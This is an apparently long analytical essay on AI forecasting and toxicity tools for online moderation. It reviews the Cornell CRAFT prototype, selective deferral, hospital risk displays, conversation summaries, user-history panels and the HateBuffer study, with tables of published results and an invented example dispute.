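Tran and colleagues prove that forecast recovery equals the accuracy a model would gain if they judged it only by its last forecast for each conversation. Under their usual rule, one score above the threshold flags a conversation permanently. CRAFT's accuracy would rise from 62.8% to 67.7% if a later score could cancel the flag. A live tool can't get the full benefit, because nobody knows in advance which forecast will be the last.

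CRAFT had the best result of the 13 models partly because it raised so many false alarms and so had more to withdraw. The next table uses the published error rates to compare the withdrawals with the number of alarms of each kind.

| Model on ChangeMyView | Share of false alarms withdrawn | Share of correct alarms withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 14% |

By this comparison, Mistral 7B was better at deciding which alarms to withdraw, despite its lower forecast recovery. A developer choosing a model for a live display should therefore look at both shares as well as the recovery figure.

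CRAFT did much worse on Wikipedia, where correct recoveries (4.5%) barely outnumbered incorrect ones (4.1%). The published rates also show how often conversations ended in an attack after CRAFT's score had fallen. Half of all conversations in each dataset ended in an attack.

| CRAFT's forecasts | Ended in an attack, ChangeMyView | Ended in an attack, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Never above the threshold | 30% | 33% |
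| Above it, then below it at the last forecast | 37% | 48% |
| Above it at the last forecast | 68% | 66% |

On ChangeMyView, a fall below the threshold was fairly reassuring, but on Wikipedia, conversations whose scores had fallen below it were almost as likely to end in an attack as the average conversation in the dataset. The prototype uses the Wikipedia version of CRAFT, so this is a reason to doubt P7's rule for falling scores. The evidence is indirect, because a score can fall without crossing the threshold and these figures do not show how many attacks came immediately after a falling arrow. Researchers could count those attacks, since the model and the conversations are public.

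Earlier comments seem to matter more for recoveries than for overall accuracy. When Tran and colleagues gave Gemma2 9B only the latest comment each time, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points, but its forecast recovery fell from +1.8 to −4.7, meaning its recoveries were now wrong more often than right. A polite comment may look harmless by itself even when earlier comments show that the dispute is unresolved.

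### How people decide when to raise an alarm

Moderators see an arrow only when they look at the list, whereas an alert can interrupt them at any time. The Cornell prototype sends no alerts, but Schluger and colleagues suggest that a later version could notify moderators when a score reaches a threshold they choose. After every comment, such a tool would have to either alert the moderator or wait. An early alert leaves more time to intervene, but waiting may show that the tension was temporary.

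In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, nine volunteers, all university students, faced this decision in a game. After a practice round, each played two rounds of ten ChangeMyView conversations, half of which ended in an attack. The volunteers earned points for raising an alarm before an attack or for reading a civil conversation to the end without raising one. After each conversation, they learned whether they had been right. Across the group, both rounds used the same 84 conversations, but no volunteer saw the same one twice.

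Between the first round and the second, the share of civil conversations they wrongly flagged fell from 24.4% (11 of 45 judgements) to 15.6% (7 of 45), compared with 36.2% for Gemma2 9B. Their accuracy rose from 62% to about 70%. This suggests that feedback helped them, but the numbers are small.

Moderators rarely get such clear feedback, because stepping in can change how a conversation ends. A training exercise with old conversations could provide it, as the game did.

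The model's score averaged 0.61 when a volunteer raised an alarm and 0.72 when the model did, so the volunteers were not simply waiting for greater tension. The score then fell after only 24% of the volunteers' alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. When the model raised a false alarm and a volunteer waited, the score then fell 78.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that people wait selectively, when they expect the tension to pass.

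Part of the difference could be statistical. The model raises an alarm the first time its score exceeds the threshold, which tends to happen when an error has pushed the score up. The next score will often be lower even if the conversation has not changed. The volunteers did not see the scores, so their alarms should be less affected by this. The percentages also exclude alarms followed immediately by the attack or the last comment, and they rely on the model's estimate of tension. But the volunteers' lower false positive rate does not depend on those estimates, because the researchers measured it from how the conversations ended.

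### Waiting when a calm reply seems likely

Kim and colleagues then tried to give the model similar patience. Their method, selective deferral, works as follows:

1. The model scores the conversation after each comment. If the score is below the threshold, it waits as usual.
2. If the score is above the threshold, a second language model, trained on ChangeMyView conversations, writes ten possible next replies.
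3. The forecasting model adds each reply to the conversation separately and calculates a new score.
4. If more than seven of the ten new scores are below the threshold, the tool holds back the alert until the next real comment, then repeats the process. Otherwise, it sends the alert.

The arrow shows the score's latest change, while the simulated replies give an estimate of the next one. In the conversation about Kepler's third law, one editor had deleted another's new section and hoped the section's author would not find this confrontational. The score reached 0.53, above the threshold, but all ten simulated replies were calm. The tool waited, the author disagreed politely, and the score fell to 0.35.

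The next table gives results for ChangeMyView. The researchers also tested other cut-offs, a version that waited at random, and a higher threshold without simulated replies.

| Alert rule | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at once | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Wait if more than 7 of 10 replies are calm | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Wait if more than 4 are calm | 69.7% | 61.1% | 21.7% |
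| Wait if more than 1 is calm | 67.2% | 51.3% | 16.8% |
| Wait at random | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Higher threshold, no simulated replies | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

With the cut-off of seven, deferral reduced the false positive rate by more than a fifth without changing accuracy. But raising the threshold, which needs no simulated replies, gave the same false positive rate with recall only 1.6 points lower. This comparison slightly favours the higher threshold, because the researchers chose it using the test conversations. Deferral was more accurate than a matching threshold at all nine cut-offs they tried, by 0.6 to 1.1 points, so its advantage seems real but small.

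The equal accuracy also depends on the dataset's artificial balance. If 5% of 1,000 live conversations derailed and the error rates stayed the same, deferral would reduce false alarms from about 326 to 254 and correct alarms from 38 to 34. Moderators would have 76 fewer alerts to check but would miss about four more attacks. The share of alerts that were correct would rise only from 10% to 12%.

Waiting can also miss the only chance to alert moderators. In the conversation about God, nine of the ten simulated replies were calm when the score reached 0.65, so the tool waited. None of the simulations predicted the sarcastic reply. The score never exceeded the threshold again, so the tool gave no warning before the rude comment. A tool could reduce this risk by putting deferred conversations on a watch list, where moderators could see them without being interrupted.

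On the Wikipedia dataset, deferral lowered the false positive rate only from 36.7% to 35.3% and reduced recall from 75.4% to 71.6%. A higher threshold did better on both measures. Kim and colleagues explain that the dataset excludes conversations with rude comments before the final one, so it contains few disputes that become heated and then calm down. Live talk pages presumably contain more such disputes, but there is no evidence yet that deferral would help there.

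The simulations extend only one comment ahead because the number of possible continuations grows quickly with each step. Kim and colleagues also suggest the opposite use, in which a tool sends an alert before the score reaches the threshold if the simulated replies indicate rapid escalation.

### Evidence from hospitals

No study appears to isolate the effect of a score-change arrow on moderators' decisions. The prototype interviews recorded what administrators thought of the arrow, and the deferral experiments tested models without moderators. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving moderators copies of old conversations, showing the arrow to a randomly chosen half of the moderators, and comparing how many derailing conversations each group opened in time.

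Hospitals have tested similar displays for patients whose condition may deteriorate. In a trial of more than 3,000 premature infants, staff could see a changing estimate of the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, for each infant in one group. According to *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, the display had no alerts, thresholds or required actions. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports that 8.1% of the infants whose risk was displayed died, compared with 10.2% of the others.

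This shows that a passive risk display can change outcomes, but the trial did not compare showing the current risk alone with showing the trend as well. Moderation also differs from sepsis care, because doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics, whereas a moderator's intervention may make a dispute worse.

A later trial with adult heart patients used a more precise version of P7's rule. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, advised nurses to assess a patient whose risk score rose by two or more within three hours. The score gives the patient's risk as a multiple of the usual risk. In past data, such rises had occurred two or three times per ward per day, so each nurse could expect about one every three shifts. A moderation team could likewise choose a minimum rise and a time window based on how many alerts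 it can handle. The nurses also continued their routine checks, so the rule did not depend on a falling score meaning that the patient was safe.

Studies of the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals calculate from vital signs, differ on how well changes in a score predict outcomes. *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality* found a link between changing scores and later deaths among 11,331 patients on general wards. But *Prognostic value of serial score measurements of the national early warning score* (Zonneveld, van Wijk and colleagues, 2022) found that short-term changes predicted outcomes very poorly for emergency patients with possible sepsis. Of the 73 patients whose scores fell by at least four points within three hours, 45.2% deteriorated within three days, compared with only 29.5% of the 61 whose scores rose by at least four.

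This is probably because a score can fall that far only if it started high, and those patients were often the sickest on arrival. Likewise, a large downward arrow on a moderator's screen means the conversation had a high risk score one comment ago.

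## Score histories: a risk score beside every comment

When a moderator clicks a row in the Ranking View, the Cornell prototype opens the Conversation View, which shows the full text of the discussion. Each comment appears with its author, the time of posting and the risk score at that moment, which is shaded in the same reds as in the Ranking View. These scores form the conversation's score history.

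Schluger and colleagues added this screen partly to help moderators see why a conversation is ranked where it is. The Ranking View alone can make very different conversations look the same. For example, a conversation with scores of 0.20, 0.48, 0.77, 0.55 and 0.54 and one with scores of 0.52, 0.54, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.54 would both end at 0.54 with the same tiny downward arrow. Only the score history shows that the first one flared up and then calmed down, and which comments a moderator should read to find out what happened.

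### What the number beside a comment refers to

CRAFT's score is a forecast about the next comment, based on everything that came before, but a number beside a comment looks like a rating of that comment. "Do you have a source for that?" might score 0.10 near the start of a discussion, but 0.45 when the same editor asks for the fifth time after four answers. A moderator who took 0.45 as a rating of the question would see nothing wrong with it and might decide that the model was broken. Placing the score in the gap below the comment, with a label such as "risk in the next reply", might prevent this confusion.

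The history shows when the score changed, but not why. A rise could come from one word in the latest comment, from how that comment relates to an earlier one, or from an error in the model. A later section covers written explanations, which are meant to give the reason for a change.

The scores in the middle of a history are also hard to check. Tran and colleagues point out that only the last comment before the outcome has a reliable label, because nothing can happen between that comment and the outcome. Labeling an earlier comment would require judging whether the conversation was already heading for an attack at that point, which is highly subjective. A site could still check the scores in bulk, for example by counting how many conversations that scored about 0.3 after their third comment later derailed, but that would not show whether a particular conversation's score should have risen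 at its fifth comment.

### Agreement between administrators and the scores

For the before-and-after test of the Conversation View, Schluger and colleagues chose several conversations from different positions in the ranking. Overall, the administrators said the scores matched their first impressions. One administrator, P2, had noticed a comment that "took it to a whole new level" and the arrival of a third person, and felt that the display was "backing up what intuitively I had said".

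The researchers expected the scores to help with monitoring only if they agreed with moderators' own judgement. This is a reasonable condition for acceptance, since experienced moderators would probably ignore a display that kept contradicting them, but agreement is weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

People's forecasts are often wrong. In Kim and colleagues' game, the volunteers caught only 48.9% of the derailing conversations in their first full round. Wikipedia's administrators presumably have more moderation experience, but they don't always follow a dispute long enough to learn whether their forecasts were right.

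Even when a moderator and the model both expect an attack, they may usually be wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 conversations will derail, moderators forecast as well as the volunteers did in their second round, and CRAFT performs as it did on the Wikipedia benchmark. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will expect an attack in about 80 conversations, of which about 20 will derail. That is a precision of about 25%, compared with 16% for the moderators' forecasts alone. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because people and models both react to visible tension and so probably make some of the same mistakes.

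Agreement between the moderators and the model would mean more if they relied on different evidence. Four of the nine administrators said they forecast only from facts about the conversation and the people in it, such as the topic, the number of participants and their experience on the site. The other five used the content and tone of the comments, which is closer to what CRAFT does. Schluger and colleagues do not report whether the two groups agreed with the scores equally often.

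The test also made agreement easy. An impression that a discussion is getting heated fits a score of 0.5 about as well as one of 0.8, and the administrators gave their opinions to the people who had built the tool. In a stricter test, moderators would write down their own probability after each comment before seeing any scores, and the researchers would compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. The researchers could also show some moderators a score history from a different conversation. If those moderators also reported a good match, the original result would be very weak evidence that the scores track moderators' impressions.

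Accurate scores might be of little benefit to a moderator who has already read the conversation and reached the same conclusion. The moderator gains confidence but no new information, and that confidence is harmful if the moderator and the score are both wrong. Scores are more useful if they save reading or correct a mistake. In *Needling Through the Threads* (Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), one Reddit moderator interviewed about a similar tool described its toxicity scores as a "second opinion" for comments they were unsure about removing.

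### When an angry editor leaves

The most notable disagreement in the test was about the way tense conversations would end. Some administrators thought the final score was too high because they did not expect the conversation to continue. One of them, P8, expected a participant to "rage quit".

P8 and the model could both have been right, because CRAFT's score estimates the chance of an attack if somebody replies. Suppose the score is 0.60 and only the angry editor might reply, with a 30% chance of doing so. The chance of an attack is then 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%. But there is also a 70% chance that the editor will abandon the discussion, and perhaps Wikipedia.

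This matters because the administrators want to keep editors as well as prevent insults. P3 said that English Wikipedia has trouble retaining editors and that incivility is a significant part of the reason. If the angry editor left, researchers who label conversations only by whether they end in an attack would record this one as civil and count the high score as a false alarm, even though a moderator might think the warning was justified.

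A display could show the risk of attack and the risk of disengagement separately. Kim and colleagues mention that researchers have also tried to forecast disengagement. An administrator who saw a low risk of attack but a high risk of disengagement might write to the editor privately instead of posting a reminder about civility in the discussion.

### Polite provocation and the problem of blame

When the score jumps beside a comment, a moderator may assume that this comment caused the trouble and blame its author, which could be unfair. P8, one of the administrators, reads the whole discussion before acting, because it would be wrong to speak to only one person "if they're being egged on".

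P3 described what Wikipedia's editors call civil POV (point of view) pushing. A civil POV pusher never swears or insults anyone, but keeps pressing an opinion until everybody else is tired of arguing. P3 would not necessarily excuse someone who eventually lost their temper in response, but thought a harsh sanction would be less appropriate. Wikipedia's guidance describes civil POV pushers as one of the most difficult problems its moderators may face.

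Several administrators therefore wanted the tool to show why a conversation might derail, and even which comment might trigger it. The invented dispute below shows why a score history is a poor guide to either. Ben has removed a paragraph from an article, and Ana wants it back. The toxicity score rates each comment alone, while the risk score is a forecast, made after each comment, of whether the conversation will derail.

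| | Editor | What the comment does | Toxicity | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | Explains why the sources do not support the paragraph | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Ana | Politely asks for an explanation | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Ben | Explains again and quotes the sources | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Ana | Thanks Ben and asks for an explanation | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 5 | Ben | Complains that he has already explained it twice | 0.10 | 0.38 |
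| 6 | Ana | Replies that, as Ben has given no reason, she will restore the paragraph | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 7 | Ben | Accuses Ana of wasting everyone's time | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 8 | Ana | Asks Ben to stay civil | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 9 | Ben | Insults Ana | 0.92 | – |

Ana ignored two explanations from Ben and then denied that he had given any. Yet measured by the score changes before the insult, Ben caused the whole problem and Ana was slightly calming. The changes after his comments add up to +0.50, and those after hers add up to −0.01.

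A better model might raise the score after comment 6, because people often lose their temper when somebody denies what they have just said. CRAFT takes earlier comments into account, so it could in principle learn this pattern. But even a perfect forecast would not show whether Ana was acting in bad faith. The text and the scores would be the same whether she overlooked the quotations or was wearing Ben down on purpose. To find out, an administrator would have to ask her or look at how she behaves elsewhere.

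Schluger and colleagues advise against using current forecasting models to assign blame, partly because the models may have learned correlations from biased training data. For example, if people who mentioned their religion in the training conversations were often attacked afterwards, a model might raise the score whenever somebody mentions theirs. A moderator looking for the comment that raised the score would then find one written by the likely victim.

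A developer might try to identify the responsible comment by deleting each one in turn and recalculating the final score. This would measure each comment's effect on the model's score, but not its effect on people. If the developer deleted comment 6, Ben's angry reply would still be there and the score would probably remain high, even though Ben might never have written that reply if Ana had not written comment 6.

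*Hanging in the Balance* (2025) identifies important moments differently. It defines a moment as pivotal if the expected outcome varies widely with what someone might say next. Suppose the possible replies to comment 6 would lead to risk scores anywhere from 0.15 to 0.70, while those to comment 8 would all lead to scores between 0.58 and 0.66. The moment after comment 6 would be more pivotal, even though the score beside comment 6 is lower and has just fallen.

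The method's developers designed it for crisis counselling, where it has some support. At the moments it identified as pivotal, counsellors took longer to reply and conversations changed course more often. The developers also released a demonstration for derailment in online discussions. Marking pivotal moments in a score history could show moderators where a calm comment might still help, without suggesting that anyone is at fault. It would not solve the problem of causes, because a model still has to estimate the possible outcomes.

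### Toxicity scores across busy discussions

Other tools show a toxicity score beside each comment instead of a forecast. These scores are easier to understand because each one describes the comment beside it, but they make polite provocation even harder to see. Ana's comments in the table, for example, never score above 0.04. In *SafeSpeech*, Tan, Lyu and colleagues criticize the general practice of classifying messages one at a time because it overlooks toxicity that emerges over a conversation.

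Discord is also difficult to moderate because its communities hold large, fast group chats with little structure, often in several channels at once. *ConvEx* (2023) describes an extended Discord interface that visualizes measures such as activity and toxicity to help moderators identify potential problems early. Eight active Discord moderators tried it. They used the display to survey activity across channels and find problematic conversations and individual messages. They also used the context to judge when the AI's analysis was reliable and to notice nuances it had missed. This suggests that scores are safer when moderators can easily read the surrounding messages. However, this small trial does not show whether moderators would find more harmful messages with ConvEx than without it.

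Needle, the tool in Liu and colleagues' study, does something similar for Reddit, where replies branch into many parallel threads. For each post, it charts the number of comments, their toxicity and their votes over time. Moderators can open the post to see separate charts for each top-level comment and its replies, with toxic comments highlighted in the text. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, so the tool will need another model when that service closes.

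Ten moderators of large Reddit communities, with 6.5 years of experience on average, each tried Needle on two days of discussions from a community they moderated. Seven found the charts for whole posts useful for noticing anomalies and trends, and eight liked the highlighting. Six found the charts for individual top-level comments less helpful, because most of these comments had few replies. The Conversation View has the same limit, because three or four scores barely show a trend.

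Six of the moderators also warned that a toxicity model can score a community's language incorrectly. Phrases that look toxic may be praise among gamers, and sports fans can sound hostile when they are only excited, so a sudden peak in the chart might be a quarrel or a celebration. Needle partly addresses this by showing how scores are distributed across the whole community, so moderators can see what is normal there and set their own threshold. The moderators changed the toxicity threshold an average of about 271 times per session, though a single drag of a slider may have counted as many changes.

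One moderator would respond to a peak by checking what people were discussing and adding related words to AutoModerator's filters. This would target a topic instead of a person, with a similar risk of error. If a peak followed news about a footballer, a filter for the footballer's name would also catch comments from people trying to calm the discussion. Liu and colleagues did not measure how long moderators took with Needle or whether they made better decisions.

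The WikiDetox visualisation, a 2019 project from Jigsaw and Cornell Tech, shows comments outside their conversations. *WikiDetox Visualization*, by Qu, Thain and Hua, describes a globe made of particles, each representing a Wikipedia comment with a toxicity score above 0.8. Dark red particles are comments still on the site, and light red ones are deleted comments. The globe arranges them by date, so neighbouring comments may come from unrelated pages. Pointing at a particle shows the comment, its page title and its scores.

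This display is a reasonable way to look for patterns across the site. An arrow shows how each month's toxicity differs from the previous month's. In the 2017 data, the share of toxic comments was roughly twice as high on users' own pages as on article talk pages. Qu and colleagues suggest that disputes may begin on talk pages and turn into personal attacks on user pages. If so, a moderator who sees only one page's score history would miss part of the dispute.

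The globe is also a moderation tool, and the missing context matters more for that use. Anyone who opens a comment can click "Detox" to have a bot delete it from Wikipedia, or "Not toxic" to report a mistake to the developers. Qu and colleagues wanted to make this easy even for people who do not edit Wikipedia, but they report no test with users. In the invented dispute, only Ben's insult scores above 0.8. Someone who found it on the globe could delete it without seeing any of Ana's comments. The two editors would still disagree about the paragraph, and Ana could go on asking for an explanation.

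## Context beside the score: age, summaries and user histories

Administrators who tried the Cornell prototype wanted information that its scores did not include. Three of the nine told Schluger and colleagues they wanted to see each conversation's age, and three wanted a summary of its latest turn. Five wanted details about the participants, such as their usernames, how long they had been on Wikipedia and what they had done there before.

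### Age and a hidden filter

P7, the administrator who liked the arrows, would check a conversation if somebody had commented in the past day or two. After two or three days without a comment, P7 said, "the conversation is probably dead anyway". P7 called this the conversation's age, but the useful figure is the time since the last comment, because a discussion that began months ago may still be active.

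This figure matters because CRAFT's score applies only if someone replies, and people rarely reply to an old comment. In the invented example below, multiplying the score by the chance of a reply reverses the order of two conversations.

| Last comment | Risk score | Chance of a reply | Chance that an attack follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days ago | 0.60 | 5% | 3% |
| One hour ago | 0.30 | 80% | 24% |

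The prototype already left out inactive conversations, but the screen did not show this. The heading above the list read only "Top 78 Conversations Sorted by Score, High to Low", so P7 had reason to distrust rows that had already passed a check for recent activity. Because the filter was hidden, an administrator who could not find a known dispute might also assume that CRAFT had given it a low score, when the tool had dropped it for inactivity. A heading such as "78 conversations with a comment in the past three days" would prevent both errors.

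The right cut-off may differ between sites. Imran and colleagues measured the time from the first sign of derailment to the first toxic comment in 159 GitHub threads. It was under 24 hours in 64% of them but more than seven days in 25%. They contrast this with Wikipedia, where they say a discussion is probably inactive after two or three days, but that figure is P7's rule of thumb. People may also have kept commenting between the first sign of derailment and the toxic comment, so the GitHub figures don't measure silence. To choose a cut-off, a site would need to know how long its conversations had been silent just before each toxic comment.

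### Why Reddit's moderators leave the queue

The time of the last comment would fit in one more column, but much of the context moderators look for would not. Most respondents to Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey left the queue for context at least sometimes, most commonly to read the surrounding discussion. They used it to interpret a comment's tone and to see whether a dispute was escalating. One moderator would remove a rule-breaking comment regardless of context but still read the thread, because other people there were probably breaking the same rule.

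Moderators also went elsewhere to look at the author's history, because a single lapse might deserve a warning, a repeated one a suspension, and a pattern of trolling a permanent ban. Others looked up how the team had handled similar cases, and 58% said they consulted fellow moderators during a review. A few looked for information outside Reddit. One moderator of a community about books searches the web to check whether a cover belongs to a real book.

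Some of the information Reddit does supply is hard to use. One moderator complained that the log of past actions can contain three entries for the same piece of content, which makes it difficult to tell a repeat offender from someone who offended once. Another pointed out that Reddit gives several kinds of spam report the same label, "spam". Items also disappear from the queue after the first action, even if the moderator still needs to lock the thread or ban the author.

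Reddit has tried to bring more context into the newer web version of its queue. Clicking an item opens a panel with the reasons for the report and excerpts from the discussion. Clicking a username opens another panel with the person's activity and karma in that community. Karma is a measure of how well others have received the person's contributions. Moderators can also attach notes to a user, and Social Media Today describes a full log of these notes and of past actions against that user in the community.

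Respondents who used the newer version of the queue still described leaving it to find the same kinds of information. An excerpt may be too short to show how a dispute developed, and the mobile app, which 72 of the 110 respondents used, has neither panel. Many left only to reach the page for banning users, although the user panel also offers bans. Some may have used an older version or not known about the option. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan do not report how often people with and without the panels left the queue, so it is unclear from the survey how much the panels help.

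The forum software Discourse takes a more numerical approach. According to Discourse's *A new review queue layout with all new features*, one tab shows how many times users have flagged the post, how many times they have flagged its author, how many posts the author has written and the author's trust level. The number of posts helps moderators interpret the flags, because three flags in 20 posts is a rate of 15%, while ten in 5,000 is 0.2%. But a flag is only an accusation, so the victim of a malicious reporting campaign could look like a habitual offender.

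Several of Reddit's moderators were also concerned about malicious reports, and some wanted information about the people who file them. Reddit now keeps self-harm reports out of the queue if it judges them to be abusive, and warns the people who sent them, according to a September announcement reprinted in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). AI-suggested removal reasons, another new feature, which PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March, help moderators explain a removal but do not give them more context for deciding on one.

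Reddit plans to end public access to its data interface by March 2027 and is moving bots to its own developer platform, which could leave some moderators with less context. In the survey, 28 respondents used third-party extensions or their own bots, partly to see user histories. Teams that built such tools on the public interface will have to move or replace them.

### Summaries of how people are arguing

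The administrators who asked for a summary said that conversations heading toward incivility often stray far from the topic in their title. They needed to know the current topic before planning how to step in.

The summaries of conversation dynamics that Imran and colleagues generated for GitHub have a different purpose, because they describe how people are arguing and leave out the subject. The researchers adapted the idea from earlier work on general conversations and gave a language model a prompt with seven steps:

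1. Identify the main elements of the discussion.
2. Exclude technical claims, code and quotations.
3. Infer what each participant is trying to achieve.
4. Identify each participant's strategies, such as rhetorical questions.
5. Track changes in tone.
6. Find the moments when tension rises.
7. Combine the results in a short summary.

Leaving out technical content helps on GitHub because programmers use words such as "kill" and "dead" in harmless ways that toxicity detectors can wrongly flag.

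When the Qwen 2.5 model based its forecasts on summaries written with the seven steps, it caught 86% of the toxic threads at a threshold of 0.3. With the earlier prompt, which relied on a few example summaries, it caught 60%. Precision fell only from 98% to 95%. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the model caught only 48% of the toxic threads with the new prompt.

Imran and colleagues then removed one step at a time to see which of them mattered.

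| Step removed | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 86.2% | 0.90 |
| Participants' aims | 96.2% | 79.2% | 0.87 |
| Strategies | 94.1% | 80.5% | 0.87 |
| Changes in tone | 89.8% | 77.4% | 0.83 |
| Rising tension | 90.6% | 78.6% | 0.84 |

Only the last two removals had a statistically significant effect on the predictions. A tool that shows summaries to moderators might do well to leave out the participants' aims, since guesses about motives are the part most likely to be unfair.

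Even a summary that attributes no motives can favour one side. In the earlier dispute between Ana and Ben, a model could write that Ben explained his edit twice and Ana kept asking for an explanation. It could also write that Ana stayed polite while Ben became more and more hostile. Both summaries would be accurate. The first would alert an administrator to possible civil POV pushing, but an administrator who read only the second would probably warn only Ben.

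The researchers analysed 30 wrong predictions. In six cases, the summary was accurate and only the prediction was wrong, so a moderator who read the summary might have noticed the mistake. But in ten of the 22 toxic threads the model missed, it had overlooked or underestimated subtle signs such as frustration, and in three it had missed sarcasm or a similar nuance. In one civil thread about changes to a game, the summary described an ordinary exchange of opinions as confrontational. Moderators who read summaries instead of threads would repeat these errors. Summaries would be easier to check if each statement linked to the comments it was based on.

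Imran and colleagues suggest adding the summaries to GitHub project dashboards, but they tested them only as input for a model, not with moderators. A summary for Wikipedia's administrators would also need to include some of what the prompt leaves out. One sentence on the current subject and another on how the participants are treating each other would be closer to what the administrators asked for.

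### The dispute over user histories

Information about participants was the most popular and most controversial of the three requests. P3 suggested listing the top five contributors to a discussion, or summarising how each person's comments usually score, which P3 called "Big Brother territory". Schluger and colleagues object that such a summary would profile people using a model that is probably biased. Errors in such models tend to be concentrated among marginalised groups, so the profiles could lead to discrimination against people who already face it.

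Reddit's moderators differ in how much of a person's history they consider. When a borderline comment might be sarcasm or a joke, one moderator checks whether its author has a record of trolling anywhere on the site. Another does "not punish a person for behavior outside of the sub", meaning the moderator's own community. Reddit allows the broader check. Its users can now hide their past posts and comments from their profiles, but Social Media Today quotes a rule that lets a community's moderators see the full history for 28 days after the person posts, comments or contacts them.

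These moderators read past comments, whereas P3's suggestion would replace the comments with a number. The dispute between Ana and Ben shows how much an average can leave out. The forecasts made after each of their comments average 0.33 for Ana and 0.34 for Ben, so the two look the same. Their toxicity scores average 0.03 and 0.29, so Ben looks ten times worse. Neither average shows that Ana ignored Ben's answers. An experienced editor who joined only heated disputes, to calm them, would get a high average forecast.

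A longer history would not correct the model's bias. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the model also adds 0.05 to the scores of people who write in a certain dialect. If the random errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error in an average of n scores is:

0.15/√n

For a single comment, the random error is usually larger than the bias. Averaging over 100 comments shrinks the random error to 0.015, but the bias stays at 0.05. The average would look precise, but most of its error would come from the dialect. This supports Schluger and colleagues' objection, because moderators would trust a profile more if it were based on many comments.

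A record of moderators' own decisions avoids the model's bias but still reflects the moderators' bias. Suppose two people each write 100 comments and break the rules in 5% of them. Moderators check 80 comments by the first person, who looks new, and 20 by the second. On average, they will record four offences for the first person and one for the second. Over-profiling of the kind that TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied on Wikipedia could produce such records. The panel could show that the rates are the same by displaying "4 of 80 checked comments removed" and "1 of 20", but the site would need to log the comments that moderators checked and left alone.

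Moderators still use people's histories when a tool leaves them out. Reddit's moderators look them up elsewhere, and may do so mainly for people they already suspect. Moderators also need a history to tell a first lapse from a tenth, and civil POV pushing may be visible only across several discussions. Showing a history is therefore easiest to justify when a moderator is choosing a sanction and the history lists dated decisions with links to the original comments. Using a person's average score to decide which conversations to watch is much harder to justify, because the person would face extra scrutiny before doing anything wrong in those conversations.

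Showing the author's history later could also limit its influence. A tool could first show the comment and its thread and ask whether the comment breaks a rule, then show the history only after the moderator has answered, to inform the sanction. Schluger and colleagues used a similar order for the scores in their interviews. If the comment might be a joke, the moderator could answer "unsure" and see the history before deciding. The tool could record how often moderators changed their answers after seeing the history, and whether they did so more often for newcomers.

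Hiding a user's history until the moderator has made a first judgement would slow down moderators who spend only a few seconds on each item, and they could still open the profile in another tab. It is also unclear whether the delay would reduce bias. A trial could test this by randomly assigning clean or bad histories to the same comments, then showing the histories to one group of moderators before their first judgement and to another group after it. If the histories affected final verdicts less when shown afterwards, the delay would be worth the extra time.

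### Hiding hateful words until the moderator asks

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested *HateBuffer*, a tool that hides part of the comment itself. They wanted to protect moderators from the distress of reading hate speech all day, which a risk-ranked queue could increase. HateBuffer covers the target of a comment with a grey box and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. Moderators can click the box or the replacement to see the original text. In one example, a comment that blames women for Korea's "downfall" appears as one that blames a hidden group for the country's "embarrassing moment".

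The researchers recruited 80 Korean speakers, 11 of whom had worked as moderators, and divided them into four groups of 20. Each participant judged the same 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. The control group saw the original text with targets and offensive expressions marked. In the table, the share of harmless comments deleted is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

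| What the group saw | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62% | 4% | 79% | 18 minutes |
| Hidden targets | 54% | 4% | 75% | 18 minutes |
| Softened wording | 67% | 7% | 80% | 26 minutes |
| Both, with originals on request | 71% | 13% | 79% | 25 minutes |

The differences in accuracy and recall were not statistically significant, although Park and colleagues highlight the higher recall in the last two groups. People in those groups also deleted more harmless comments, so they may have become stricter without becoming better at recognising hate speech. One participant who saw only softened wording often deleted comments by "imagining the worst-case scenario". The groups were small and individuals varied widely, with recall ranging from 5% to 98% in the control group alone, so the study could easily have missed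 a real effect in either direction.

The results for wellbeing were mixed. The three groups with altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe than the control group did, averaging about 3.6 compared with 3.9 on a five-point scale. Of those asked about the softened wording, 75% agreed that it had helped protect their mental wellbeing. But mood worsened and fatigue increased in every group, with no significant difference between groups. On a mood scale from −24 to +24, the average fell from 12.0 to 2.0 in the control group and from 10.4 to −0.3 in the group with the full tool.

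Park and colleagues suggest that the milder wording did less harm per minute but kept people reading for longer. People who saw it took about 40% longer, partly because they tried to guess the original words. The sessions were also short, and a benefit might appear only over a full working day. But if moderators must review a fixed number of comments, the extra time would add up too.

In interviews, half of the ten users of the full tool said they often opened the original comments because they could not judge them otherwise. One explained that the comment about Korea's downfall would not have been hate speech if the hidden target had been criminals instead of women. Sometimes the grey box hid a slur used as the target's name. Another user avoided the originals to reduce stress and opened the offensive wording only twice. If a tool hid user histories until moderators asked for them, some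 moderators would probably open every history and others hardly any, so similar cases might be treated differently.

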